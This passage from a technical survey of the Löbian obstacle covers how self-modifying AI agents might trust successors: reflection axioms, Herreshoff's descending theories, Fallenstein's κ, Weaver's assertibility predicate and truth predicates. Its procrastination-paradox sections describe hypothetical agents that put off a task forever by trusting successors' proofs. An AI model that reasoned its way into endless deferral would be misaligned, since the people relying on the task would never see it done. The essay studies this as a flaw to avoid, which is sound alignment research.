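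The new theories are consistent if ZF is. Łełyk and Walsh give a proof for a nearly identical sequence constructed by Albert Visser, and the same argument works here:

1. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. The condition in D_n is false, so D_n proves only what PA proves. D_{n−1} is then equivalent to T1 on the ladder, D_{n−2} to T2, and D0 to T_n. ZF proves that every theory on the ladder is consistent, so D0 is consistent.
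2. So ZF proves "if D0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
3. If D0 were inconsistent, ZF could check the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would be inconsistent.

So D0 is consistent if ZF is. D0 proves the Π1 sentence Con(D1), and a consistent theory that contains PA can't prove a false Π1 sentence, so D1 is consistent too. The same argument applies to each later theory in the sequence.

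However, every D_n also proves that ZF is inconsistent. To derive this, let E_n be D_n with Con(ZF) as an extra axiom.

1. Con(ZF) implies that the condition holds for every n, so E_n proves the reflection axioms for D_{n+1}.
2. Suppose E_{n+1} were inconsistent. D_{n+1} would then prove ¬Con(ZF), and by reflection ¬Con(ZF) would be true, which contradicts the extra axiom. E_n can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that E_{n+1} is consistent.
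3. PA can verify the first two steps for every n at once. By the short proof above, every E_n is inconsistent.
4. Since adding Con(ZF) to D_n gives a contradiction, D_n proves ¬Con(ZF).

The original derivation instead turned each proof in D0 into one in D1 by raising every index by 1, which is harder to justify inside PA.

Almost all mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent, though no one can prove it without assuming something at least as doubtful. If they are right, ¬Con(ZF) is a false sentence of L that PA doesn't prove. Like the axiom ¬Con(T), it misleads the agent at the gate, which in this case searches endlessly for a contradiction in ZF. In every model of D0, the number that codes the contradiction is larger than all the ordinary numbers. The sequence in effect has that many steps, so an agent can go down it indefinitely without reaching the bottom.

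Replacing ZF with a better theory would not make the sequence sound. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. Sound theories are 2-consistent, and the full reflection axioms for a theory imply that it is 2-consistent. So if a program can list an endless chain of successors, each fully trusted by its parent, the chain must include unsound theories. For sequences too complicated for a program to list, Łełyk and Walsh find that whether the same limit applies depends on how the sequence is described in arithmetic. The constant κ, another device in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, avoids the false theorem by weakening the trust.

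### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares give an example of an agent that trusts its own proofs too much. Its goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. Because it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so waiting is acceptable. Every later version reasons the same way, so no one ever presses the button.

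In the model, pressing the button is the fallback policy and has utility 1, while waiting has the utility that the agent's next version obtains. If the agent's theory contained its own reflection axioms, the earlier three-line argument would justify waiting. Such a theory is inconsistent anyway, so one might dismiss this result.

Herreshoff's consistent theories allow the same mistake. Suppose agent n reasons in D_n and presses the button only if a sufficiently long search finds no proof that waiting will work. D_n proves that agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a proof in D_{n+1} that some agent will press it. By reflection, D_n also proves that such a proof would be correct. Every agent therefore finds its proof and waits, and every D_n has the false theorem "some agent presses the button". The theories remain consistent because in each of their models an agent presses the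 button at a time later than every ordinary number.

Agents on the finite ladder avoid this. An agent that starts with T7 can put off the task at most seven times, because T0 gives it no general argument for waiting. An agent that reasons in ZFC and keeps that theory can't justify waiting even once, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is what prevents the paradox in ZFC, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. This seems a strong reason not to treat the obstacle as a mere technical nuisance.

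The paradox doesn't depend on formal proofs. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities has almost the same problem. Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but gave no positive result about successors. Demski and colleagues sketch some results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

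A more limited kind of trust can continue forever without false theorems. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* keeps Herreshoff's condition but replaces the reflection axioms with the single statement that the next theory is consistent. These theories are consistent if ZF is, so the added axiom in each is true and every theory is sound. Each theory proves that the Π1 theorems of the next are true, because a consistent theory that contains PA has no false Π1 theorems. An agent can therefore approve endless successors when its goal is a statement such as "the world is never destroyed", as long as a finite calculation can settle whether the world still exists at a given time. The goal of pressing the button sooner or later does not have this form. Fallenstein's theories also prove Con(PA), so even with this limited trust they are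 not conservative over PA.

### Theories too weak for Gödel's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, so another possible way to avoid it is to use less arithmetic. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) studies consistent systems that prove their own consistency. One axiom of such a system states that the system, including this axiom, has no proof of a contradiction. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent.

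Willard's systems avoid the obstacle of Gödel's theorem by not proving that every two numbers have a product. They treat "x × y = z" as a relation between three numbers and can still prove many facts about it, such as that the order of x and y doesn't matter. Repeated multiplication produces very large numbers in a few steps, and roughly speaking, the proof of Gödel's theorem needs such numbers to code proofs about proofs.

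A system can prove a stronger form of its own consistency if it gives up more arithmetic. A system in which addition always has a value can prove that it is consistent under semantic tableaux, a method of proof that doesn't allow lemmas. A system that gives up even the axiom that every number has a successor can prove that it is consistent under ordinary methods of proof. Willard reports that these results are close to the best possible, since no natural system that keeps the successor axiom proves its consistency under ordinary methods, and most systems that prove multiplication always has a value can't prove their consistency even under tableaux.

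Many of the weakest systems still prove all the Π1 theorems of PA, when these are written with relations instead of functions. But an agent that starts with PA can't reach any of Willard's systems by extending its theory, since it would have to drop axioms. Switching to one would also give it less than it needs, because a theory that proves its own consistency may still prove a false sentence "c → G". Willard describes the self-knowledge of these systems as fragmentary.

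### Giving up introspection

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for a way to avoid Löb's theorem in the logic of knowledge and belief. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and many also assume positive introspection: an agent who knows φ knows that it knows φ. Löb's theorem follows from positive introspection and three other assumptions: the agent knows every theorem, it can apply modus ponens to what it knows, and the language has self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection for both knowledge and belief.

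A logical agent doesn't have that option, because its version of positive introspection, "if T proves φ, then T proves that T proves φ", is a theorem of PA.

The proposal also fails for knowledge itself. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent can reason about self-referential sentences, so let γ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know γ":

1. Suppose the agent knows γ. Then γ is true, so the agent does not know γ. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not know γ.
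2. That is what γ states, so γ is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows γ, which contradicts the first line.

The argument, a version of one that Richard Montague published in 1963, does not use positive introspection. It doesn't apply to Ahrenbach's notion of belief, because beliefs may be false. But for the same reason, a parent that believes what its successor has proved still cannot infer "c → G" from "the successor has proved c → G".

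## Trust that adds no theorems in the old language

The acceptance rule excludes every useful reflection axiom, because these axioms are sentences of L. To express trust without adding theorems in L, several researchers have used a new symbol, either to attach a condition to the trust or to weaken its conclusion. The acceptance rule allows most of these extensions, but it is less obvious what an agent can do with them.

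### A constant that limits trust

Benja Fallenstein devised the constant κ (kappa), which *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents as a way around the Löbian obstacle. It stands for a natural number that the axioms do not specify. Let Tκ be T with κ added to its language and with this axiom for every formula φ of the new language:

if Tκ proves φ, and κ > 0, then φ[κ − 1].

Here φ[κ − 1] is φ with κ − 1 in place of every κ. As in uniform reflection, φ may contain variables. The axiom can refer to Tκ itself for the same reason that a program can refer to its own source code. With this axiom, an agent that learns that Tκ proves "the gate stays shut for κ minutes" can conclude that the gate stays shut for κ − 1 minutes, if κ > 0. Each use of the axiom lowers κ by one.

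A short argument shows that Tκ is conservative over T:

1. Take any model of T and let κ name 0.
2. The condition κ > 0 is false, so every new trust axiom is true.
3. If T has induction, its instances with κ are also true, because they are ordinary instances about the number 0.
4. Every model of T therefore expands to a model of Tκ, so Tκ is conservative.

We can also turn this into a translation of proofs. If we replace κ with 0 throughout a proof, each trust axiom becomes an implication whose condition, 0 > 0, is false, so T proves the implication. The part about what Tκ proves doesn't change, since φ occurs there only as a code number.

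If T is consistent, adding the axiom κ > 0 makes the extension non-conservative. When φ is 0 = 1, the trust axiom implies that if κ > 0, then Tκ does not prove 0 = 1. Since Tκ contains T, Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Con(T)", and adding κ > 0 makes Con(T) a theorem.

Larger values of κ have stronger consequences. Suppose T proved ¬Con(T). Then Tκ would prove κ = 0, and if κ > 0, the trust axiom would give κ − 1 = 0. So if κ > 1, T doesn't prove ¬Con(T), which means that T + Con(T) is consistent. In general, if we start the ladder of reflection axioms with T0 = T, then Tκ with the axiom κ ≥ n proves everything that T_n proves. The constant in effect stands for a rung of the ladder, but Tκ doesn't determine which one.

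If T is sound, the theorems of Tκ are true whichever number κ names. They are true when κ names 0, because the trust axioms are then vacuously true. If they are true when κ names n, they are also true when κ names n + 1, because the trust axioms then require only that Tκ's theorems hold when κ names n.

### An endless line of successors

Fallenstein introduced the idea in a 2012 post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, with a game about self-modification. The score starts at 1. In each round, the program in control sees the source code of a possible successor. It can stop and keep the score, double the score and hand control to the successor, or self-destruct and lose everything. To avoid losing the score, a program should accept only successors that never self-destruct and that apply the same standard to their own successors.

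A program is safe for n steps if no series of at most n moves, starting with its own, can end in self-destruction. Let A be an agent that searches a fixed number of proofs in Tκ. It accepts a program p if it finds a proof that p is safe for κ steps, and otherwise it stops and keeps the score. Tκ proves that A itself is safe for κ steps:

1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove, so suppose κ > 0.
2. By its source code, A never self-destructs, and it accepts p only if Tκ proves "p is safe for κ steps".
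3. By the trust axiom, p is safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. A's own move is harmless and the next κ − 1 moves are too, so A is safe for κ steps.

The proof is short and doesn't simulate what A will do, so A can find it and accept a copy of itself, or a version that searches longer. The copy can do the same, and so on forever. Unlike an agent going down the ladder, none of these agents has to give up any theorems, because they all reason in Tκ. If T is sound, "p is safe for κ steps" is true for every value of κ, and no successor ever self-destructs.

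The original post used a slightly different theory, in which the agent trusts the theory on rung κ of a ladder that starts with PA. That theory is conservative over T1 but not over PA, because even when κ = 0 it contains the reflection axioms for PA. Fallenstein pointed out that a variant in which the agent trusts rung κ − 1, and only if κ > 0, is conservative over PA. To recover the strength of the whole ladder, one could add the axioms κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on. Fallenstein later marked the post's proof as faulty and posted a second attempt.

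In the discussion, Wei Dai and others proposed solutions without trust axioms. In one kind, the agent accepts a successor after proving that the successor behaves exactly like the agent's current program. Yudkowsky replied that all such methods he and Herreshoff had considered treat rewriting oneself as a special kind of action. An agent that used one couldn't build a copy of itself out of transistors, because the special treatment wouldn't apply to that copy.

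κ provides a general argument about successors, but only for goals that can be stated with a step count. If the licensing sentence "b → G" doesn't contain κ, conservativity ensures that T already proves it whenever Tκ does. Conservativity also blocks the procrastination paradox. The agent with the button can prove "if κ > 0 and I wait, then someone will press the button", but it can't remove the condition κ > 0. If T is sound, the agent never gets permission to wait for a press that will not come.

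### A predicate that imitates provability

Matthews (1992), in *Reflection in Logical Systems*, wanted to let proof assistants reason about their own proofs. Writing out Gödel's definition of Prov_T in such a system is laborious and easy to get wrong. Matthews proposed to add a new predicate Pr instead, and to take as axioms the laws that Martin Löb had identified for provability:

- if the theory proves φ, it also proves Pr(φ)
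- if Pr(φ → ψ) and Pr(φ), then Pr(ψ)
- if Pr(φ), then Pr(Pr(φ))

Let U be T plus these laws, extended to formulas with variables. Let T′ be U plus all the trust axioms "if Pr(φ), then φ". The rule for inferring Pr(φ) from φ applies only to theorems of U. If it applied to every theorem of T′, we could derive a contradiction from a sentence λ equivalent to "not Pr(λ)", by the argument that defeats Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge.

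Matthews and Simpson (1996) proved in *Reflection using the derivability conditions* that T′ is conservative over T. Their theorem covers every consistent T that has a mechanically recognisable set of axioms and contains primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak theory whose induction applies only to formulas without "for every" or "for some". They had hoped that T′ would prove everything that follows from T and its reflection axioms, which would have let an agent move to successively stronger theories without first defining provability.

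Leaving variables aside, the proof starts with any model of T and lets Pr hold of a sentence exactly when U proves it.

1. If U proves φ, then Pr(φ) is true by definition.
2. If U proves φ → ψ and φ, it proves ψ, so the law for implications is true.
3. If U proves φ, it proves Pr(φ), so Pr(Pr(φ)) is true.
4. The expanded model is therefore a model of U, and every theorem of U is true in it.
5. If Pr(φ) is true, U proves φ, so φ is true. The trust axioms are therefore true as well.

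Most of the published proof deals with variables in models that contain infinitely large numbers. In these models, Pr must also hold of any formula about such a number that is an instance of a general theorem of U.

In models of this kind, an infinitely large number can count as a proof of 0 = 1. Prov_T(0 = 1) is then true, but Pr(0 = 1) is false because no finite proof exists. T′ therefore can't prove in general that Prov_T(φ) implies Pr(φ).

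An agent would need to infer Pr(φ) from Prov_T(φ). When its successor proves "c → G" in T, the agent learns Prov_T(c → G), but it can apply the trust axiom only to Pr(c → G). If we add the implications Prov_T(φ) → Pr(φ) as axioms, T′ can derive φ from Prov_T(φ). T′ then proves all the reflection axioms for T, and therefore Con(T), so it is no longer a conservative extension of T.

### Conservative without a translation

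Setting κ to 0 translates every proof in Tκ into a proof in T. Matthews and Simpson proved that no such translation exists for T′. Suppose replacing Pr(x) with some formula H(x) of L turned every theorem of T′ into a theorem of T. T would then prove "if H(φ), then φ" for every sentence φ of L, and it would prove H(φ) whenever it proved φ. The argument against Ahrenbach's logic uses only these two properties and a self-referential sentence, which is available in T, so T would be inconsistent.

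An agent that wants to convert a proof in T′ into one in T can't simply substitute a formula for Pr.

The conservativity theorem also depends on keeping Pr out of T's induction axioms. Let T be IΣ1, which is PA with induction restricted to Σ1 formulas. Matthews and Simpson show that T′ proves induction for every formula B if we treat Pr as Σ1 and allow induction on it, which seems reasonable because Prov_T is Σ1. Let A(x) be the statement "if B(0), and B(y) implies B(y + 1) for every y, then B(x)".

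1. Logic alone proves A(0), and that A(x) implies A(x + 1).
2. U therefore proves Pr(A(0)) and, for every x, Pr(A(x) → A(x + 1)). By the law for implications, Pr(A(x)) implies Pr(A(x + 1)).
3. Induction on the formula Pr(A(x)) gives Pr(A(x)) for every x.
4. By the trust axiom, A(x) holds for every x, which is induction for B.

T′ now contains PA, so it proves Con(IΣ1), which PA proves and IΣ1 does not. The argument does not use the third law of provability. Matthews and Simpson conjecture that the extension would be conservative if the rule for Pr, the law for implications or the trust axioms applied only to sentences without variables.

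The same method can't take an agent beyond PA, because the extension of PA is conservative over PA even with induction on formulas that contain Pr. Each proof in the extension uses only a limited amount of induction, so it belongs to a fragment for which PA can prove the reflection axioms. We can translate the proof by reading Pr as provability in that fragment. Different proofs may need different fragments, so this is consistent with there being no single translation that works for every proof.

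Matthews claimed in 1992 that adding Pr and the trust axioms to PRA produces a theory that contains PA. Given the later theorem, this can be correct only if PRA's induction also covers Pr, which the 1996 paper doesn't allow. So the agent gains either no theorems in L or all the theorems of PA, depending on whether induction covers Pr. This detail is easy to overlook, but a description of a proposed extension has to specify it before anyone can judge whether the extension is conservative.

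### Weaver's assertibility predicate

The mathematician Nik Weaver made the opposite choice, keeping the step from provability to the new predicate and giving up the step from the predicate to truth. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, writes □φ for "φ is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ. Let T contain PA, and let T□ be T with axioms that include:

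- if φ, then □φ
- if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ
- □(φ(n) for every n) exactly when, for every n, □φ(n)
- every other axiom of T□ is assertible

There are also axioms for "and", "or" and "for some", and the induction axioms cover formulas with □. Weaver uses constructive logic for these formulas and keeps the usual logic for purely arithmetical sentences.

T□ proves a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible. The proof is by induction on proof length, since the axioms are assertible and the rules of inference preserve assertibility. This gives the link from Prov to □ that was missing for Pr.

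T□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For any number n, T□ proves the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T□". If the sentence is true, T□ proves it by calculation, and if it is false, T□ is inconsistent and proves everything. Each such sentence is therefore assertible, and since this holds for every n, the general statement Con(T□) is assertible too. T□ can't then prove Con(T□) itself, because it has no axiom that leads from □φ to φ.

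Weaver observes that every model of T becomes a model of T□ if we let □ hold of every number, and infers that T□ is consistent if T is. The same observation shows that T□ is conservative over T. Every sentence of the form □φ is true in this interpretation, so all the axioms for □ are true. To check the induction axioms, we replace each subformula of the form □(t) with 0 = 0, which turns them into ordinary induction axioms. Making this replacement throughout a proof in T□ of a sentence of L turns it into a proof in T of the same sentence.

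This reading makes even □(0 = 1) true. If T is consistent, T□ therefore can't prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

### Permission to act on assertible sentences

Since T□ is conservative, it gives the agent no new permissions under the original licensing rule. A theorem of the form □(b → G) is not a theorem of the form b → G. To make □ useful, Weaver adds the box rule, which lets □φ license every action that φ licenses.

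MIRI's 2014 interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* gives the example of an agent that must prove a spaceship won't blow up before building it. The agent writes a program to fill in the details of a tedious proof, and the program reports success. The agent knows the program works correctly, so it knows a proof exists, but it still has to go through the proof line by line before it may build the ship.

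A simpler change to the licensing rule would let Prov_T(φ) license whatever φ licenses. If T is sound, this adds no permissions in principle, since T proves Prov_T(φ) only if it proves φ. But the agent may be able to prove Prov_T(φ) when a proof of φ is too long to write out. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, takes a similar approach to successors. The agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving directly that a successor is safe. Payor credits the idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier.

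The simpler rule doesn't cover every case. Suppose the agent can prove that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, is true, and that there is a proof of the ship's safety if the hypothesis is false. The agent then knows "φ or Prov_T(φ)" but may not know which, so it can't use the simpler rule. Either alternative implies □φ, so the box rule lets the agent build the ship.

Weaver also considers ignoring provability predicates when deciding what a sentence licenses. That would be unsafe, because removing them can make a true sentence false. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing "PA proves" from both clauses gives "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to ¬Con(PA).

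The box rule gives the agent much more than convenience. For every sentence φ of L, T□ proves that the reflection axiom for φ is assertible:

1. Either Prov_T(φ) or not Prov_T(φ), since this is ordinary arithmetic.
2. If Prov_T(φ), then □φ. Since φ implies "if Prov_T(φ), then φ", that implication is assertible as well.
3. If not Prov_T(φ), then "not Prov_T(φ)" is assertible. It also implies "if Prov_T(φ), then φ", which is therefore assertible.

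Suppose T with its reflection axioms proves "b → G". The proof uses finitely many of these axioms, all of them assertible, so T□ proves □(b → G) and the box rule permits b. The agent therefore has at least the permissions it would have gained if the reflection axioms had been added to T, but there are no new theorems in L. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep the gate shut may now start the program that searches for a contradiction in T and opens the gate if it finds one.

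### Delegating to a successor

The box rule helps an agent accept a particular conclusion from an assistant. Approving a successor is harder, because the parent has to accept in advance every action the successor might take. Weaver suggests avoiding this problem by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. In a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

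If the successor must act, the parent can use repeated boxes. Suppose the parent may act on a proof that its goal, G, follows with nine boxes in front of G. It can then build a successor that needs a proof with eight boxes. If the successor proves that its action leads to G with eight boxes, the parent knows that this result is provable and therefore assertible, which adds the ninth box. The successor can build an agent that needs seven boxes, and so on, until the last agent has to prove G with no boxes.

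For an endless chain, Weaver uses the descending constants c0, c1, c2, …, with c_i = c_{i+1} + 1. Agent i may take an action b if it proves that b leads to G with c_i boxes. Agent 0 can justify building agent 1 as follows:

1. If I build agent 1, it will take some action b, having proved that b leads to G with c1 boxes.
2. What it has proved is assertible, and so is the fact that it takes b.
3. So it is assertible that G holds with c1 boxes. This is G with c1 + 1 boxes, and c1 + 1 = c0.

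The argument requires a proof that agent 1 will act at all. Weaver also assumes without proof that the results about T□ still hold with the extra constants. All the agents reason in the same theory, and because the constants have no definite values, the agents' licensing rules are effectively equivalent.

The endless chain seems to bring back the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent presses the button only if a long search finds no permission to build a successor. Agent 0 can prove that agent 1 will either press the button or have a proof that its successor is acceptable. Pressing the button achieves G, and G implies G with any number of boxes, so agent 0 gets permission to build agent 1. Every later agent can find the same proof, so none of them presses the button. With nine boxes, agents can pass on the task at most nine times.

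In his interview with MIRI, Weaver mentions this danger and a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that formalizes the idea that only nonstandard solutions of this kind seem possible. He preferred Fallenstein's constant to the other approaches then available, but thought the description of the problem was missing something essential.

### The risk in the licensing rule

When T is sound, the box rule is reliable for sentences of arithmetic. Weaver proves that if φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, T□ does not prove φ, with or without any finite number of boxes in front of it. In the proof, Weaver marks sentences as false in stages. At stage 0, false sentences of arithmetic are marked, but no sentence of the form □φ is. At each later stage, □φ is also marked if φ was marked at the stage before. No theorem of T□ is ever marked. If φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, φ is marked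 at stage 0, □φ at stage 1, □□φ at stage 2, and so on, so none of these is a theorem.

The box rule can permit every action even when the agent's theory is consistent. One example is PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency. With □ added, it proves that 0 = 1 is provable and therefore assertible. Since 0 = 1 implies every sentence, every sentence is then assertible. If the agent at the gate has this theory along with its axioms about the switches, the original licensing rule does not permit it to press the right switch. The box rule permits any action, including that one, even though adding the axioms for □ is conservative.

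The constant κ has the same weakness. If T is PA + ¬Con(PA), then Tκ proves κ = 0, because κ > 0 would imply Con(T). Every program is safe for 0 steps, so the agent in the game may accept a successor that immediately self-destructs.

Even with a sound T, a change in the logic of □ can be disastrous. Suppose we assume that every sentence containing □ is either true or false. The extension is still conservative, since □ can still hold of every number. But take a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not assertible":

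1. If λ, then □λ. But λ also implies "not □λ", so λ is false. "Not λ" is therefore assertible.
2. Suppose □λ. Then λ and its negation are both assertible, so 0 = 1 is assertible.
3. Suppose not □λ. That is equivalent to λ, which is false, so this case is impossible.
4. Since one of the two cases must hold, 0 = 1 is assertible.

Constructive logic avoids this result because it doesn't assume that one of the two cases must hold. A test for conservativity gives the same result for both versions, although one of them permits every action when combined with the box rule.

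The risk has therefore moved from the axioms to the licensing rule. As with the predicate "Safe", the hazard is that permission depends on a new symbol. Weaver's version is far better motivated, because it comes with a proof that the assertible sentences of arithmetic are true if T is sound. But an agent also needs to assume that T is sound to justify adding the reflection axioms directly.

Confining trust to the licensing rule still has a practical advantage. If the designers lose confidence in T's soundness, they can withdraw the box rule or restrict it to actions with minor consequences. They don't have to find out which theorems in L depended on the trust, because none did. With added reflection axioms, the agent's old and new conclusions would be in the same language, and the designers would have to check the proofs to see which ones relied on the new axioms.

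A designer who wants the acceptance rule to control actions would have to apply it to everything the agent may act on. Under the box rule, that includes every sentence φ of L for which T□ proves □φ. One such sentence is Con(T), which T doesn't prove if T is consistent, so Weaver's proposal would fail this stricter test.

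## Adding a truth predicate

An agent that adopts the reflection axioms for T needs one axiom for each sentence or formula. It would be simpler to have a single sentence stating that everything T proves is true. The single sentence also has uses that the list lacks. Before deciding whether to trust a successor, for instance, the agent might try to prove "if everything this program proves is true, then running it achieves G", and an infinite list of axioms can't be the first half of an implication. With a predicate True for the true sentences of L, the agent can write:

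for every sentence φ of L, if Prov_T(φ), then True(φ).

Logicians call this sentence global reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* describes it as the most natural and full expression of a theory's soundness.

### Why truth needs a new symbol

Prov_T is a formula of L, but True can't be one. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of L holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of L. Suppose H(x) were such a formula. The construction that gave Gödel's sentence γ also gives a sentence λ of L that is equivalent to ¬H(λ).

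1. If λ is true, then H(λ) is true. But λ is equivalent to ¬H(λ), so λ is false.
2. If λ is false, then H(λ) is false. So ¬H(λ) is true, and λ is true.

This is the liar paradox, which *Truth & Paradox* (Halbach, 2017) introduces with a sentence labelled (1): "(1) is not true". Gödel's γ causes no such contradiction, because a sentence can be true without being provable.

For each number n, L has a formula True_n that defines truth for the sentences of L with at most n quantifiers ("for every" and "for some"). The liar sentence built from True_n has more than n quantifiers, so True_n doesn't apply to it. To express truth for all sentences of L, the agent has to add a new symbol, True, and give it axioms. The axioms must cover only sentences of L, because a truth predicate that applied to sentences containing True would bring back the paradox.

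The simplest axioms are the T-sentences, "True(φ) exactly when φ", one for each sentence φ of L. Adding them to PA is conservative, even with induction for formulas that contain True. A proof uses only finitely many T-sentences, so we can choose an n at least as large as the number of quantifiers in any of them. Let True_n be the formula of L that defines truth for sentences with at most n quantifiers. If we replace True with True_n throughout the proof, each T-sentence becomes a theorem of PA, and the induction axioms become ordinary ones. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) traces this argument back to Tarski. Longer proofs may need a larger n, and by Tarski's theorem no single formula of L works for all of them.

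The T-sentences don't prove general facts about truth, such as "for every sentence φ, either φ or its negation is true". Tarski rejected them as a complete theory of truth because such a theory "would lack the most important and most fruitful general theorems" (quoted in Halbach 2015, *Classical compositional truth*).

### The compositional axioms

A better set of axioms, also based on Tarski's work, explains the truth of a sentence in terms of its parts:

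- An equation s = t is true exactly when s and t have the same value.
- ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not true.
- "φ or ψ" is true exactly when φ is true or ψ is true, and similarly for "and".
- "For every x, φ(x)" is true exactly when φ(n) is true for every number n, and similarly for "for some".

Many versions add a technical axiom called regularity, which states that replacing a term with another of the same value doesn't affect whether a sentence is true.

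These axioms prove every T-sentence. For example, "for every x, x + 0 = x" is true exactly when "n + 0 = n" is true for every number n, which holds exactly when n + 0 = n for every n. They also prove general facts, because each axiom is a single sentence about all sentences of L.

PA with the compositional axioms is called CT⁻ if induction covers only formulas of L, and CT if it also covers formulas that contain True. CT⁻ is conservative over PA, but CT is not, because it proves Con(PA). Matthews and Simpson's extension of PA with a predicate Pr is conservative whether or not induction covers formulas that contain Pr.

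### Why truth without induction is conservative

In the intended model, True can hold of the true sentences. But to prove conservativity, we need to show that every sentence PA can't refute is true in some model of CT⁻, and these models may contain infinitely large numbers. Some of those numbers count as codes of infinitely long sentences, and True has to obey the compositional axioms for these sentences as well.

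Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan showed in 1981 that this is possible in every countable, recursively saturated model of PA. A model is recursively saturated if, whenever a program lists conditions on x and each finite set of them is met by some object, some object meets them all. *The Structure of Models of Second-order Set Theories* (2018) notes that every completion of PA has such a countable model. So if PA doesn't prove φ, then PA + ¬φ has such a model, and we can add True to it. The result is a model of CT⁻ in which φ is false, so CT⁻ doesn't prove φ either.

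Ali Enayat and Albert Visser later found a more flexible proof. Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło (2021), in *The two halves of disjunctive correctness*, use a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with any model M0 of PA. We look for a larger model M1 in which the same sentences of L hold of the old objects, and in which True obeys the compositional axioms for every sentence coded in M0.
2. Such a model exists if we can satisfy these requirements for any finite number of formulas at a time. Among finitely many formulas, some have no parts in the list. We choose freely which of these are true, unless they are equations or an earlier stage has settled them. The compositional axioms then determine the rest.
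3. Repeat the construction to get M2, M3 and so on. In the union of all these models, True obeys the axioms for every sentence.

Leigh (2013), in *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination*, works with proofs instead of models. An earlier proof of this kind by Volker Halbach had a critical error. Halbach's proof removed the steps about True from a derivation one by one, but this works only if the sentences to which those steps apply True have a fixed limit on their complexity. Leigh supplied the missing argument that every derivation can be rewritten to have such a limit.

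Leigh's theorem covers any theory with a mechanically recognisable set of axioms and a small amount of arithmetic, including one with axioms about switches and gates. It can also be proved in a theory weaker than PA. An agent can therefore prove that the compositional axioms are conservative over its own theory, and adopt them under the acceptance rule.

The agent can then state global reflection, but it can't prove this principle if its theory is consistent, because global reflection implies Con(T), as the reflection axioms do. The acceptance rule therefore forbids the agent from adding global reflection as an axiom.

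### How induction for truth proves consistency

CT proves global reflection for PA by going through a derivation line by line. This is easier in a version of logic where every line is a sentence and the only rule is modus ponens.

1. Every axiom is true. Take, for example, the induction axiom for a formula φ(x). Suppose that φ(0) is true, and that φ(n + 1) is true whenever φ(n) is. By induction on the formula True(φ(n)), φ(n) is true for every n.
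2. If "φ → ψ" and φ are true, then ψ is true, by the compositional axioms.
3. Take any proof in PA. If all the lines before line n are true, then line n is true, because it is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by modus ponens. By induction on n, every line is true.
4. So everything PA proves is true.
5. The equation 0 = 1 is not true, so PA doesn't prove it. This is Con(PA).

The third step breaks conservativity. It uses induction on the statement "every line up to line n is true", which contains True. The first step also uses induction for True, but we could avoid this by adding "every axiom of PA is true" as an axiom, and Leigh proved that CT⁻ remains conservative with that addition.

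CT⁻ can prove that each line of any particular hundred-line proof is true. It can't prove that every line of every proof is true, because some of its models contain "proofs" with infinitely many lines. Such a "proof" can start with true axioms and end with 0 = 1 without having a first false line.

CT proves far more than Con(PA). In *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction*, Enayat and Pakhomov (2018) remark that CT "dwarfs" PA, since it has the same theorems in L as ACA, a theory of sets of numbers. If T is PA, the agent that wants to keep the gate shut can use CT to justify starting the program that searches for a contradiction in T.

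If T is unsound, the extra induction can make the theory inconsistent. For example, adding the compositional axioms to PA + ¬Con(PA) gives a consistent theory, because the addition is conservative. If we then allow induction for True, the theory proves Con(PA), which contradicts its axiom ¬Con(PA).

CT doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle either. A parent that reasons in CT can approve a successor that reasons in PA, which has no truth predicate. To approve a successor that reasons in CT, the parent needs a second truth predicate for sentences that contain the first, so each successor must again reason in a weaker theory than its parent.

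### Models with no room for truth

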